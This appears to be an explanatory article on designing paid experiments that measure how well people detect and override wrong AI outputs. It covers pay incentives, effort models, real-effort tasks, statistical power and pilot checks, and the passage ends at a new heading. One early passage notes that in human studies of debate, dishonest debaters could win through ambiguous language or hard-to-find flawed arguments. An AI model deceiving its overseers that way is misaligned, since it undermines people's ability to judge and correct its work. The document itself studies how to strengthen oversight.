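# Designing incentivized experiments that measure how well people oversee AI

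## What an oversight experiment is and why participants are paid

Human oversight of AI means checking what an AI system produces and stepping in when the system is wrong. An oversight experiment measures how well people do this. The experimenter shows participants, called overseers, a set of AI answers, which may be replies, labels, pieces of code or records of what an AI agent did, and pays them according to how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. The experimenter's independent knowledge of which answers are right is called the ground truth. The practice of paying participants for performance comes from experimental economics, where researchers have debated for more than half a century when it works.

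Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight broadly as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. On their account, it can succeed through handover (a person takes over when the system fails), error detection, or synergy (person and AI together do better than either alone). Oversight experiments mostly concern error detection, which includes deciding to override as well as noticing the error, since suspecting a mistake prevents no harm if the overseer lets it through. The experimenter also has to count the good answers that an overseer rejects, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error without being a useful overseer.

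Suppose an overseer reviews 40 AI answers to factual questions, of which 10 are wrong, so the error rate is 25%. She accepts or rejects each one. She gets $5 for taking part and 10 cents for every correct decision, which means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If she rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 3 of the 30 right ones, her detection rate is 60%, her false alarm rate is 10%, and her 33 correct decisions earn her $3.30 on top of the $5.

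### Who needs oversight measured

Companies that build AI models train them on human judgments, so they need to know how good those judgments are. Human judges say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and the developer uses those preferences as a training signal. If the judges keep making the same kind of mistake, the training signal will contain it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has invited research on this problem. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and idiosyncratic prior beliefs among the causes of such mistakes. The agenda's standard case is a model that knows more about the task than its judges do. For instance, a judge may be unable to tell from reading code whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people judge such work, for example by giving the judge an AI assistant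 or by having two models argue against each other in front of the judge.

AISI assumes that each output has a quality that somebody could in theory know, even if the judge cannot see it at the time, but an experimenter must already know the answer to score participants. AISI also asks researchers to try scalable oversight methods on human participants, to investigate how to design such studies, and to run small trial experiments first. Its example is OpenAI's human studies of debate, in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws were hard to find. A trial with people can expose such a fault before anyone trains a model with the method.

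Organizations that use AI for sensitive decisions have a legal reason to care how well people oversee it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design and supply these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to detect anomalies, to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a machine's output. The deployer, which is the organization that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under the European Commission's *Article 26* text. These rules do not apply yet. According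 to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* on artificial intelligence, the Council gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, and the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside other products.

Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch, so it is unclear how anyone would show compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options. The cheapest is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to overtrust AI. An organization could satisfy every item while its overseers let errors through. The most expensive option is an empirical test, which is in effect an oversight experiment. Overseers monitor a system for a set time, and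 researchers record whether they detect the bad outputs and override them correctly.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests require people trained in empirical methods, that the results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Some harms also lack a clear ground truth. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an experimenter cannot simply mark an output "unfair" and count who noticed. The method therefore suits factual and technical errors best. Langer and colleagues suggest combining it with a checklist and using the empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result.

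Oversight experiments are needed because overseers neither reliably catch errors nor reliably miss them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes overseers who rely too heavily on automated systems and so miss wrong or unfair outputs, but also cases where human operators did find the machine's mistakes. Training overseers and showing them the system's confidence scores have both helped in some studies, but not consistently.

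### What a score mixes together

The overseer in the example missed 4 of the 10 wrong answers, but her 60% detection rate doesn't show why. She may have known too little to recognize the errors (ability), known enough but skimmed (effort), or read carefully but had nothing to check the answers against (the information and tools that the experimenter supplied). These causes call for different remedies. For example, an employer would waste money on training if the overseers already knew enough but were bored.

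Camerer and Hogarth (1999) describe a version of this split in economic terms in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for performance. They treat the result of any task as the joint product of capital (the knowledge and skills a person brings), labor (mental effort) and production (what the task demands). Design details such as the instructions and the display affect production. They argue that useful skill builds up over days or years, while an experiment lasts one to three hours. If they are right, a change in pay during a session can change effort while ability stays roughly the same. An experimenter who changes the pay but keeps the AI answers and the tools the same can therefore attribute a difference in scores to effort.

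We can infer less when higher pay leaves scores unchanged, because participants may have been trying hard already, or they may have tried harder at a task too difficult for extra effort to help. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study by Libby and Lipe in which participants had to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents per item, with a $5 bonus for each of the top five performers. Those paid by results worked about three minutes longer. The extra effort helped them recall more items, 12.0 on average against 9.8 for the flat-pay group, but it made little difference when they only had to recognize the items on a list, where the scores were 16.3 and 15.8.

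Effort can even lower a score. In a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, also in the review, participants predicted from students' grades which of them had won honors. They had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and a warning that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right. The researchers did not measure effort directly, but a natural interpretation is that the paid participants did worse because they tried harder. An overseer facing a fairly accurate AI is in much the same position. Trying harder could lead the overseer to reject more good answers, so a drop in score would be weak evidence of low effort.

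The effects of tools are also hard to separate from the effects of effort. A display that highlights doubtful claims gives the overseer information, but it may also make checking less tedious, and Camerer and Hogarth note that people find it easier to attend to an engaging task. Recording how long the overseer spends on each answer helps separate the two effects, though time is only a rough measure of effort.

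### Why economists pay by results

The standard argument for paying participants comes from Vernon Smith, who shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics for his experimental work. To study how people act when they value accuracy, an experimenter must know that they do value it, but participants arrive with motives of their own. Smith's solution, which he called induced value, was to pay participants based on the actions under study, so that wanting the money gives them a reason to care about the task. Healy's course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, list the conditions for this as Smith gave them in 1982. Three of them matter most here.

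Nonsatiation is the condition that people prefer more of the reward to less. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states it for a costless choice between two options that differ only in how much they pay. If M(a) is the money that action a brings, U is the value a participant puts on money, and U always rises with M, then the action with the highest M(a) also has the highest U(M(a)). The experimenter therefore needs to know only that participants prefer more money to less, not how much each of them values a dollar.

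Saliency means that the reward depends on what participants do and that they understand how. In the running example, the 10 cents per correct decision is salient, but the $5 is not, because the overseer gets it whether or not she reads the answers.

Dominance is the hardest condition to meet. It requires the reward to outweigh everything else participants care about, including avoiding the effort of thinking. Smith writes the participant's utility as U(M, E), where M is the reward and E is the effort it takes to earn it. He concedes that the experimenter then controls only the gross value of an action, because the net value also depends on how burdensome the participant finds the effort, which nobody observes. He advises making rewards large relative to the complexity of the task.

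The running example shows how a sensible-looking payment can easily fall short of this. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an answer properly. An overseer who accepts all 40 answers unread is right on 30 of them and earns $3.00. Checking all 40 without making a mistake earns $4.00, so 80 minutes of careful work brings in one extra dollar, or 75 cents an hour. The payment is salient, and more of it is better than less, but few people would find it worth the effort. A low detection rate under these terms might only mean that participants decided checking wasn't worth the pay.

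Healy lists two further conditions, privacy and parallelism. Privacy means that participants see only their own payoffs, so envy, generosity and the wish to come first don't affect the results. Parallelism is the assumption that laboratory findings also hold outside the laboratory.

Smith wrote in 1976 that asking people to imagine that accuracy matters often works in simple tasks, but he thought imagined rewards "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs" (quoted in Gneezy, 2026, *Experimental methods*). Uri Gneezy, an experimental economist, thinks his colleagues have become too rigid about money. People bring other motives to a task, such as curiosity or pride in doing it well, and payment can displace them. In an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini, participants who received a small payment for solving IQ questions did worse than participants who received none. Gneezy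 also reports a study in Nairobi in which Enke and colleagues offered more than a month's pay for avoiding common errors of reasoning. Response times rose by 40%, but performance improved slightly or not at all.

Camerer and Hogarth had found something similar across their 74 studies. The most common result was no change in average performance. Where pay did matter, the difference tended to lie between no performance pay and some, and raising it further did less. But they also found that pay helps most often in judgement tasks where effort responds to money and improves the result, along with dull clerical work where interest fades. Checking AI answers has a good deal in common with both, which makes it a better candidate for payment than most of what economists study. Gneezy, for all his criticism, would keep payment as the standard practice and relax it where there is a reason to. For oversight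 that seems right. The case for paying does not need the claim that unpaid people are careless. It rests on the fact that an experimenter who pays nothing for accuracy cannot say what a careless participant was giving up. (Payment also works only on people who believe they will receive it, one reason economists forbid lying to participants.)

### Kinds of effort and kinds of comparison

Economists study effort in experiments in two ways, which Charness, Gneezy and Henderson (2018), in *Experimental methods*, call stated effort and real effort. With stated effort, participants choose a number and a formula turns it into an outcome. For example, an overseer might buy units of "checking" at 5 cents each, with each unit raising the chance that the computer flags an error, and never read an AI answer. The experimenter sets the cost of effort and so knows it exactly. With real effort, participants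 do the work, and their results depend on how well they do it. The burden is the boredom and strain each person feels, and Gneezy adds that it changes as people tire or lose interest. Stated effort can show whether people will pay for checking when it is worth the price, but not whether they would spot the errors, so measuring detection requires real effort. Participants in real-effort experiments are usually paid a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit completed correctly, like the 10 cents in the running example.

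A claim about the effect of pay also needs a comparison. In a between-subjects design, each participant works under only one condition. The audit study did this by giving some people the flat fee and others the payment per item. Such a design relies on random assignment to even out differences in ability between the groups. In a within-subjects design, the same person works under every condition. Kahneman and Peavler used this design in a memory study that Camerer and Hogarth also review, offering each participant 1 cent for some words and 5 cents for others. Participants remembered 55% of the 5-cent words and 18% of the 1-cent words. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the 5-cent words, which is a physical sign of mental effort. Differences in ability cannot explain these results, because the same people were offered both amounts. The drawback of this design is that participants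 see the pay change and may guess what the experimenter is testing.

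## Testing whether a task responds to effort

An experimenter who varies pay to learn about effort needs a task on which trying harder changes the result. On many tasks effort makes little difference, and it is hard to tell which ones by looking at them. Economists used one popular task for several years before anyone varied only pay between groups. When someone did, output depended very little on pay.

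### Four standard tasks

Economists designed the best-known real-effort tasks to answer other questions. Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund had participants add up sets of five two-digit numbers, to compare how men and women perform under piece rates and tournaments. Johannes Abeler and colleagues had them count the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, a job that is dull and of no use to anybody, to test whether people stop working once they reach the income they expected. Nisvan Erkal and colleagues had them encode words by swapping letters for numbers, so that participants earned the money that they could later give away. (AI models can now do all of this, so an experimenter who runs such tasks online cannot assume that a person did the work.)

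David Gill and Victoria Prowse developed the slider task and used it in 2012 to study disappointment aversion, the dislike of getting less than one expected. Participants see 48 sliders, each set at 0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and have two minutes to drag as many as possible to exactly 50. Gill and Prowse (2018), in *Measuring Costly Effort Using the Slider Task*, list its advantages: it requires no prior knowledge, it is identical every time, luck plays little part, nobody can score by guessing, and two minutes of work gives a finely graded result. Checking AI answers has almost none of these advantages. Knowledge matters a great deal, every answer is different, and an overseer who rejects answers at random will catch some errors. Oversight scores will probably be noisier than slider scores, so a weakness that appears even with sliders deserves attention in oversight experiments.

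Output is also an imperfect measure of effort. *Real-Effort Tasks in Experiments* (Waloszek, 2021) compared seven common tasks and found that ability, personality and motivation explained much of the difference in people's results. Waloszek recommends very simple tasks for measuring effort in isolation and realistic tasks for imitating a job. An oversight experiment has to do both, so it cannot avoid differences in skill and has to measure them.

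### A model of effort

Araujo, Carbone and colleagues (2015), in *The Slider Task*, write down the choice that a participant faces. She picks a level of effort e, between 0 (none) and 1 (all she can give), to maximize

w·f(e) − c(e)

where w is the piece rate, f(e) is the output that her effort produces and c(e) is what the effort costs her, in money terms. If e*(w) is her best choice at piece rate w, the experimenter observes only the output, Y(w) = f(e*(w)). The task is suitable for studying pay only if Y rises when w rises. When the best choice lies between the two extremes, it satisfies w·f′(e) = c′(e), which means that she stops where the money from a little more effort just equals its cost. A higher piece rate moves that point up.

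In the running example, let e be the share of the 40 AI answers that the overseer checks properly, and suppose she accepts the rest unread. If a proper check always leads to the right decision, she makes f(e) = 30 + 10e correct decisions on average, since accepting everything gets her 30. Suppose c(e) = 4e² dollars. Checking all 40 answers is then as unpleasant to her as losing $4, and each further answer is more tiresome than the one before. Her best choice is e* = 1.25w, with w in dollars. She checks 5 answers at 10 cents per correct decision, 20 at 40 cents and all 40 at 80 cents.

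Her expected detection rate rises from 12.5% to 50% to 100%, while her correct decisions rise only from about 31 to 35 to 40. Quadrupling the pay from 10 to 40 cents quadruples her detection rate but adds just 12% to her correct decisions, because most of them were right without any effort. An experimenter who looked only at the total number of correct decisions could easily conclude that pay hardly matters, so detection and false alarm rates are better measures for this test.

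The model also shows how output can fail to respond to the piece rate. For example, a participant who enjoys the task, or at least doesn't mind the effort, will work as hard as she can at any piece rate. Someone who likes catching an AI's mistakes might behave this way.

The participant may also be making her maximum effort already, because even that is easy for her. In the example this happens above 80 cents. At $2 per decision she still checks 40 answers, because there are no more to check. Higher pay also has no effect when a task is so unpleasant that she gives up no matter how much the experimenter offers.

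Finally, effort may barely change output. If 9 of the 10 wrong answers concern matters that she cannot judge however long she looks, then f(e) = 30 + e, and 80 minutes of checking gains her one more correct decision. Raising the pay from 10 to 40 cents then leads her to check two answers instead of half of one, and the effect on her score is too small to see.

### The dispute over the slider task

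By 2015 many experimenters were using sliders to test whether things like feedback or competition made people work harder. Araujo and colleagues tested whether higher pay made people complete more sliders. They gave 148 students one practice round and ten paid rounds each, at a fixed rate of 0.5, 2 or 8 cents per slider, which came to about $4, $16 or $65 an hour. The 42 students on the lowest rate averaged 26.1 sliders per round, the 43 on the middle rate averaged 26.6, and the 63 on the highest rate averaged 27.3.

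Economists express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in pay. When pay changes this much, the elasticity depends on which pay level is used as the base, so Araujo and colleagues divided each change by the midpoint between its low and high values. Output rose by 1.2 sliders, which is 4.5% of the 26.7-slider midpoint. Pay rose by 7.5 cents, which is 176% of the 4.25-cent midpoint. The elasticity is therefore about 0.025, where 1 would mean that output grows in proportion to pay.

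Practice and differences between people affected the score much more than the piece rate did. After adjusting for both, Araujo and colleagues estimated that raising the piece rate from 0.5 to 8 cents added about one slider, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Practice added more than four sliders between the first round and the tenth, and the standard deviation between people was 3.5 sliders. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters of the students said they would not have done less at any lower piece rate.

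Detecting a small effect takes many participants when people's scores vary widely. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Araujo and colleagues resampled their own data and found that reaching 80% takes about 90 people per group when comparing pay of 0.5 and 8 cents, and nearly 200 per group when comparing 2 and 8 cents. Even with 200 per group, a comparison of 0.5 and 2 cents would miss the effect almost two times in three. They concluded that most slider experiments were too small, and that several recent experiments reporting "no effect" had probably missed a real one. An oversight experiment that tests whether a warning or a second reviewer makes people more careful could miss a real effect in the same way. If the score does not respond to a large change in pay, it is unlikely to respond to a subtler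 motive.

Araujo and colleagues could not say why the response was so weak. Before the experiment, all ten of them had tried the task unpaid. Each had worked as hard as possible to beat a personal best and found that trying harder didn't help. This could mean that they were already making their maximum effort, or that effort makes no difference to the score. The best student placed 46 of the 48 sliders in a round, so the scale didn't cap anyone's score, but that doesn't show that students could have placed more.

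The response had looked larger in Gill and Prowse's original experiment. They paired participants to compete for a prize that varied between 10 pence and £3.90 from round to round, and each slider raised a player's chance of winning by one percentage point. Among the 60 players who went first in their pairs, output rose from about 22 sliders at the smallest prize to about 26 at the largest. Araujo and colleagues converted the prizes into cents per slider and calculated from these data that raising the rate from 0.5 to 8 cents would add 3.3 sliders, three times their own estimate. When they left out six players with very low output, the figure fell to 2.7, still significantly higher than theirs.

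The two designs differ in ways that could explain the gap. Gill and Prowse showed each person both high and low prizes, which may have led people to think the high ones called for more work. Placing more sliders also reduced the opponent's chances of winning, so some players may have held back out of consideration when the prize was small. Finally, players saw each other's scores. Araujo and colleagues suspect some mixture of these differences, but they cannot separate them with their data.

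Gill and Prowse (2018) do not reply directly to this criticism. They defend the task on the grounds that its two-minute rounds allow many measurements of each person. About 65% of the variation in their data came from lasting differences between people, which can be removed by comparing each person with herself. They estimated that an extra pound in the prize added about 0.7 sliders. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 0.16 when they compared people with themselves over ten rounds. With only one round per person, it was 0.83, and they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

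That is a strong argument for measuring people repeatedly, but it doesn't answer the main objection. Repetition makes an estimate more precise without showing whether participants responded to the money or to what they thought the experimenter wanted. Even if they were responding to the money, the response was modest, since they completed only 18% more sliders for a prize 39 times as large. This also fits poorly with Gill and Prowse's method for estimating each person's cost of effort, which assumes a cost function that makes effort proportional to the prize. Under that assumption, output should have been 39 times as high.

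### Tasks with a stronger response

In *What Motivates Effort?* (2017), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope found a clearer effect of pay with an even simpler task. Online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The study reports results for 9,861 people in 18 groups of about 550. Workers whose points earned them nothing averaged 1,521 points. The average was 2,029 at 1 cent per 100 points, 2,132 at 4 cents and 2,175 at 10 cents.

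Most of the response came from paying something instead of nothing, as Camerer and Hogarth had found across older studies. Among the paid groups, the elasticity was only about 0.03, hardly more than for sliders. Araujo and colleagues had no group without a piece rate, so sliders might show a similar jump between no piece rate and a low one. A test that pays every group a piece rate can miss the range where pay matters most.

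To explain why people work for nothing at all, DellaVigna and Pope add a term s to the model, which stands for pride, enjoyment or a sense of duty. With p as the pay per point, a worker maximizes (s + p)·e − c(e), where e is now the number of points. They assume that the cost of effort rises as a power of e, which gives

e* = ((s + p)/k)^(1/γ)

Here k sets the overall level of the cost of effort and γ sets how steeply it climbs. The model has three unknowns (s, k and γ), so average output at three pay levels is just enough to determine them. DellaVigna and Pope used the groups at 0, 1 and 10 cents and obtained a γ of about 33, so the cost of effort rises steeply as people near their limit. Ten times the pay then raises output by about 7% (a factor of 10^(1/33)). They checked the model on groups they had not used to fit it. At 4 cents, it predicted 2,116 points and the actual figure was 2,132.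 For a group paid 1 cent per 1,000 points, it predicted 1,893 and the actual figure was 1,883.

A later experiment by the same researchers, reported in *Stability of Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2019), used work closer to checking AI answers. Online workers read handwritten conscription cards from the Second World War and typed in each man's occupation. Some workers had ten minutes to code as many cards as they could. They averaged 53.8 cards with no piece rate, 59.4 at half a cent per card, 57.2 at 2 cents and 56.3 at 5 cents. Each average had a standard error of almost 2 cards, so the figures show no reliable response to pay.

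Other workers coded 40 cards for a fixed fee and could then code up to 20 more. At the same four pay levels, they coded 8.6, 12.6, 15.2 and 17.4 extra cards. The elasticity was about 0.45, among the highest in the literature.

| Task | Pay compared | Average output | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders, two-minute rounds (Araujo and colleagues) | 0.5 and 8 cents per slider | 26.1 and 27.3 | 0.025 |
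| Key presses, ten minutes (DellaVigna and Pope) | 1 and 10 cents per 100 points | 2,029 and 2,175 | 0.03 |
| Conscription cards, ten minutes (DellaVigna and Pope) | 0.5 and 5 cents per card | 59.4 and 56.3 | under 0.01 |
| Extra conscription cards, up to 20 (DellaVigna and Pope) | 0.5 and 5 cents per card | 12.6 and 17.4 | 0.45 |

The work was the same in both versions of the card task, but the workers had different choices. Someone who has to stay for ten minutes anyway gains little by slacking, whereas someone who is free to leave gives up her own time for every extra card. Araujo and colleagues suggest that experimenters give participants something else to do or set the cost of effort directly.

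The extra-cards measure is limited for research on oversight because it captures how long people are willing to work, not how carefully they work. Most workers coded either none of the extra cards or all 20. An overseer who reviews more answers doesn't necessarily review them better, so an oversight experiment that lets people stop early still has to record which errors they catch.

Even experts have difficulty predicting which version of a task will be informative. DellaVigna and Pope asked 55 academic experts how closely the rankings of 15 ways to motivate workers would match between the two card versions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The average forecast was 0.61, but the result was 0.27. DellaVigna and Pope attribute the gap largely to noise in the ten-minute version. When they showed half the forecasters how weakly that version responded to pay, the forecasts barely changed. Experimenters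 designing a new oversight task should therefore not rely on intuition to judge whether it will be informative.

### How much to pay overseers

None of these experiments involved AI, so applying their results to oversight takes some inference. The right level of pay depends on what the experimenter wants to know. For example, a developer testing whether people can catch a certain kind of error needs to rule out lack of effort, so pay should be high enough that raising it further no longer improves the score. In the worked example, that point is 80 cents per correct decision. At 10 cents, the same overseer would catch about one error in eight, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the overseer couldn't recognize the rest.

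The flat part of the curve is convincing only if the last increase in pay was large. Going from 10 to 12 cents would leave almost any score unchanged. The experimenter should also watch for a decline in scores at the highest pay, since the students in the honors experiment did slightly worse with pay than without it.

An employer who wants to know how well oversight works in practice needs the whole curve of score against pay. Reviewers at a bank or a hospital usually earn a salary and get nothing extra for each error they catch, so no single piece rate matches their situation. The curve at least shows how much of their potential performance depends on motivation. The time real reviewers spend on each answer can give a rough idea of where they fall on the curve. If they spend 30 seconds, the most relevant part is where participants also spend about 30 seconds.

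The curve also matters for comparing tools. For example, overseers who see the AI's doubtful claims highlighted might catch 60% of errors at low pay and 65% at high pay. Overseers who get the source documents instead might catch 40% at low pay and 85% at high pay, because the documents help only those who read them. An experiment run only at low pay would show that highlighting works better, even though the documents work better at high pay.

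### When pay makes no difference

When groups on different pay get the same score (a null result), the overseers may all have been working at full effort, or the errors may have been too hard for effort to help. The difference in pay may also have been too small to matter to the overseers, or they may not have understood the bonus. Another possibility is that the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

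Two real changes can also cancel out. In the running example, the overseer caught 6 errors and wrongly rejected 3 right answers, which gave her 33 correct decisions. If higher pay made her more suspicious, she might catch 8 errors and wrongly reject 5 right answers, and still make 33 correct decisions. Only the separate detection and false alarm rates would show that her behavior had changed considerably.

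An experimenter can distinguish many of these explanations by running a pilot with at least three pay levels and recording the time spent on each answer. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes, and three groups earn nothing, 10 cents and $1 per correct decision. If time per answer rises with pay from 20 seconds to 60 to 110 but the detection rate stays at 30%, people tried harder and it didn't help. The experimenter should then look for easier errors or give overseers better means of checking. If all groups spend about two minutes, effort was probably near its maximum even without pay for accuracy. If all groups spend 20 seconds, even $1 failed to motivate them, and the experimenter can ask a few questions about the payment rule to find out whether they understood it.

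Two pay levels are not enough to show how scores change with pay. If both are in the range where more pay no longer raises scores, the experimenter will see no effect, even though pay may matter a great deal at lower levels. If scores do differ between the two levels, the experimenter still cannot tell whether they have stopped rising. A fourth level is useful for checking a curve fitted to the other three, as DellaVigna and Pope did with their 4-cent group. Time records can also mislead, because some participants leave a page open and do something else. Logging which sources participants open and when they last moved the mouse helps identify those who do this.

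### A validation checklist

A pilot should answer these questions before the main experiment begins.

- Does the score respond to pay? Different people should work at different piece rates, with everything else the same, and the experimenter should compare their detection and false alarm rates. Araujo and colleagues propose that the effect should be large relative to learning and to differences in ability, as well as statistically significant.

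- How much do people improve with practice? Slider scores kept rising over ten rounds even though everyone had practiced first. An experimenter can compare the first 10 AI answers with the last 10, using sets of equal difficulty. If the same person works at several pay levels, their order should vary between participants, or else practice will look like an effect of pay.

- How much do people differ from one another? This determines the size of the experiment. For 80% power, each group needs roughly 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² people. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, finding a difference of 10 points takes about 64 people per group, and finding a difference of 5 takes about 256. Giving everyone a first set of answers at the same pay lets the experimenter adjust for ability and recruit fewer people.

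- Would the same person get a similar score again? Participants should return after a week or so for a new set of answers of equal difficulty, and the experimenter should correlate the two scores. Ten wrong answers are too few for a reliable score. An overseer whose true detection rate is 60% will find 5, 6 or 7 of them about two times in three, and more or fewer the rest of the time. If true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between two sittings will be only about 0.5. With 40 wrong answers it would be about 0.8, but at an error rate of 25% that means reviewing 160 answers.

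- Do scores pile up at the bottom or the top? A total near 30 correct decisions may reflect no checking at all. If most people catch 9 or 10 of the 10 errors at the lowest pay, the errors are too easy for the experiment to show any improvement. If hardly anyone catches more than one at the highest pay, the errors are too hard, or overseers need better tools to find them.

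## Giving effort a real cost

The workers who coded conscription cards responded strongly to pay when they were free to stop, and hardly at all when they had to stay for ten minutes. Most laboratory sessions resemble the ten-minute version. Participants have promised an hour of their time, and their only alternative to the task is to stare at the screen. They give up little by working hard, so they may do it at any wage.

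In the running example, few people would spend 80 minutes at home checking answers for one extra dollar. But if the session lasts 80 minutes whatever the overseer does, the overseer gives up almost nothing to earn the dollar, and checking at least passes the time. The experimenter might record a detection rate close to 100% and wrongly conclude that people check AI work carefully for very little money.

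### Effort as time taken from something else

Dutcher, Salmon and Saral (2020), in *Is “Real” Effort More Real?*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2024, argue that many real-effort experiments contain no cost of effort at all. They start from the standard economic account of work. A person has T minutes and divides them between x minutes of work and ℓ minutes of anything else, so as to maximize

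W(y(x)) + L(ℓ), where x + ℓ = T

Here y(x) is what she earns in x minutes, W is the value she puts on those earnings and L is the value of the other activity. She works until another minute's earnings are worth as much to her as the minute she gives up. If the other activity is worth nothing, she works for all T minutes at any wage above zero. The cost of effort c(e) in the earlier model stands for the value of whatever she could have done instead.

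People may even find idleness unpleasant. Dutcher and colleagues cite research by Wilson and colleagues in which people chose painful electric shocks over sitting idle for a few minutes. They also describe how Engel re-examined experiments in which participants kept working after the pay stopped, which researchers had attributed to a moral commitment to work. When Engel let participants switch to another activity, they generally did so once they had earned their money. Likewise, an overseer who checks more answers than the pay justifies might be conscientious or bored.

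The argument is weaker for mental strain. Participants also choose how hard to concentrate in each minute, but Dutcher and colleagues ignore this because pay had so little effect on slider scores. They infer that concentrating costs less than half a cent per slider and round it down to zero. That seems fair for a few minutes of dragging sliders, but following a long piece of code for an hour is more tiring, and an overseer can look at the code without following it. Some cost of effort therefore probably remains in an oversight experiment even when participants have nothing else to do, but the experimenter doesn't know how large it is.

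### Whether real work changes behavior

Gill and Prowse defended real effort by arguing that actual work makes an experiment "more realistic and less sterile". They thought this would make people more likely to act on the same motives they have outside the laboratory. Dutcher and colleagues reply that this claim needs evidence that people choose differently when they do real work than when they pick a number, and that their choices with real work are closer to their behavior outside the laboratory. A fair test of whether the choices differ must hold the cost of effort constant, which earlier comparisons usually failed to do.

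One such comparison concerned teamwork. Bortolotti, Devetag and Ortmann had found that groups cooperated well when they counted coins, while groups that chose numbers often failed to. Choosing a high number cost money, whereas the coin counters had little else to do. Dutcher and colleagues therefore gave everyone real work and varied only its cost. In groups of four, 48 students counted zeros in strings of digits for ten two-minute rounds. Each member earned 20 cents times the lowest number of strings that anyone in the group completed for the team. Half of the groups could only work for the team. In the other half, members could also count strings for themselves at 10 cents each, so every string they counted for the team cost them 10 cents.

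Members gave the team 14.15 strings per round when they had no private option and 5.5 when they had one. Their total output hardly differed (14.15 and 13.77), so members with a private option worked about as hard but directed much of their work to it. Dutcher and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because successful cooperation also raised earnings by more in the groups without a private option. But they point out that contributions fell over time only in the groups with a private option, as one would expect if members held back after giving more than the others.

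A second experiment compared real and stated effort. Participants received ten tokens per round and could keep each one for 20 cents or give it to their group, which paid each of its four members 10 cents. Some participants earned their tokens by typing financial data that a researcher needed. Others typed the same data without being told of any use for it, and a third set received tokens at intervals while they could play tic-tac-toe. The three sets of participants gave away an average of 5.19, 5.92 and 5.45 tokens, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Real Effort Versus Chosen Effort in Experiments* (2007) also supports treating the two methods as equivalent.

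The token experiment has limited bearing on oversight. It included only 22 groups. Everyone who typed had to complete all ten lines, so the experiment tested how people share what they have earned, not how carefully they work. Detection can be measured only when people do real work, so oversight experiments need a way to attach a known cost to that work.

### A price for each move

Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2016), in *Combining “real effort” with induced effort costs*, did this by charging participants for every mouse click. In their ball-catching task, balls fall from the top of the screen for 60 seconds and the participant clicks to move a tray left or right beneath them. She earns P tokens for each ball she catches and pays C tokens for each click. If e clicks catch f(e) balls, she maximizes P·f(e) − C·e, and her best number of clicks satisfies

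f′(e) = C/P

A participant should keep clicking until the next click would add only C/P of a ball, where C is the cost of a click and P is the pay per ball. If a click costs 5 tokens and a ball pays 10, she should stop when another click would add only half a ball. Clicking takes very little physical effort, so the experimenter knows nearly all of what it costs her.

To turn this into a number, the experimenter needs the curve f. Gächter and colleagues had 64 participants play 30 paid rounds each, and from their clicks and catches estimated the curve as roughly f(e) = 10.1 + 5.5√e − 0.003e². Its slope is 2.75/√e − 0.006e, which falls to one half at about 19.5 clicks. Participants averaged 18.6.

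| Pay per ball (tokens) | Price per click (tokens) | Predicted clicks | Average clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 34.5 | 30.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

Only the predictions of 6.9 and 34.5 differ from the actual averages by more than chance would explain. The curve came from the same participants whose clicks it predicts, which makes accurate prediction easier, but predictions of one session from the other's data were about as accurate. Doubling the pay per ball had almost no effect when clicks were free, as with sliders, but raised the number of clicks by two-thirds when clicks cost 5 tokens.

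The table also shows whether participants cared about anything the experimenter hadn't priced, such as boredom or the fun of catching balls. If they didn't, doubling both the pay and the price should leave the number of clicks the same, because C/P doesn't change. Participants made 18.6 clicks at the lower stakes and 18.4 at the higher. An online version of the task produced the same pattern of responses to pay and price, but the relation between clicks and catches was too unstable for numerical predictions. Experimenters who price an oversight task online can therefore expect to predict the direction of a change, but not its exact size.

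### A price for each source opened

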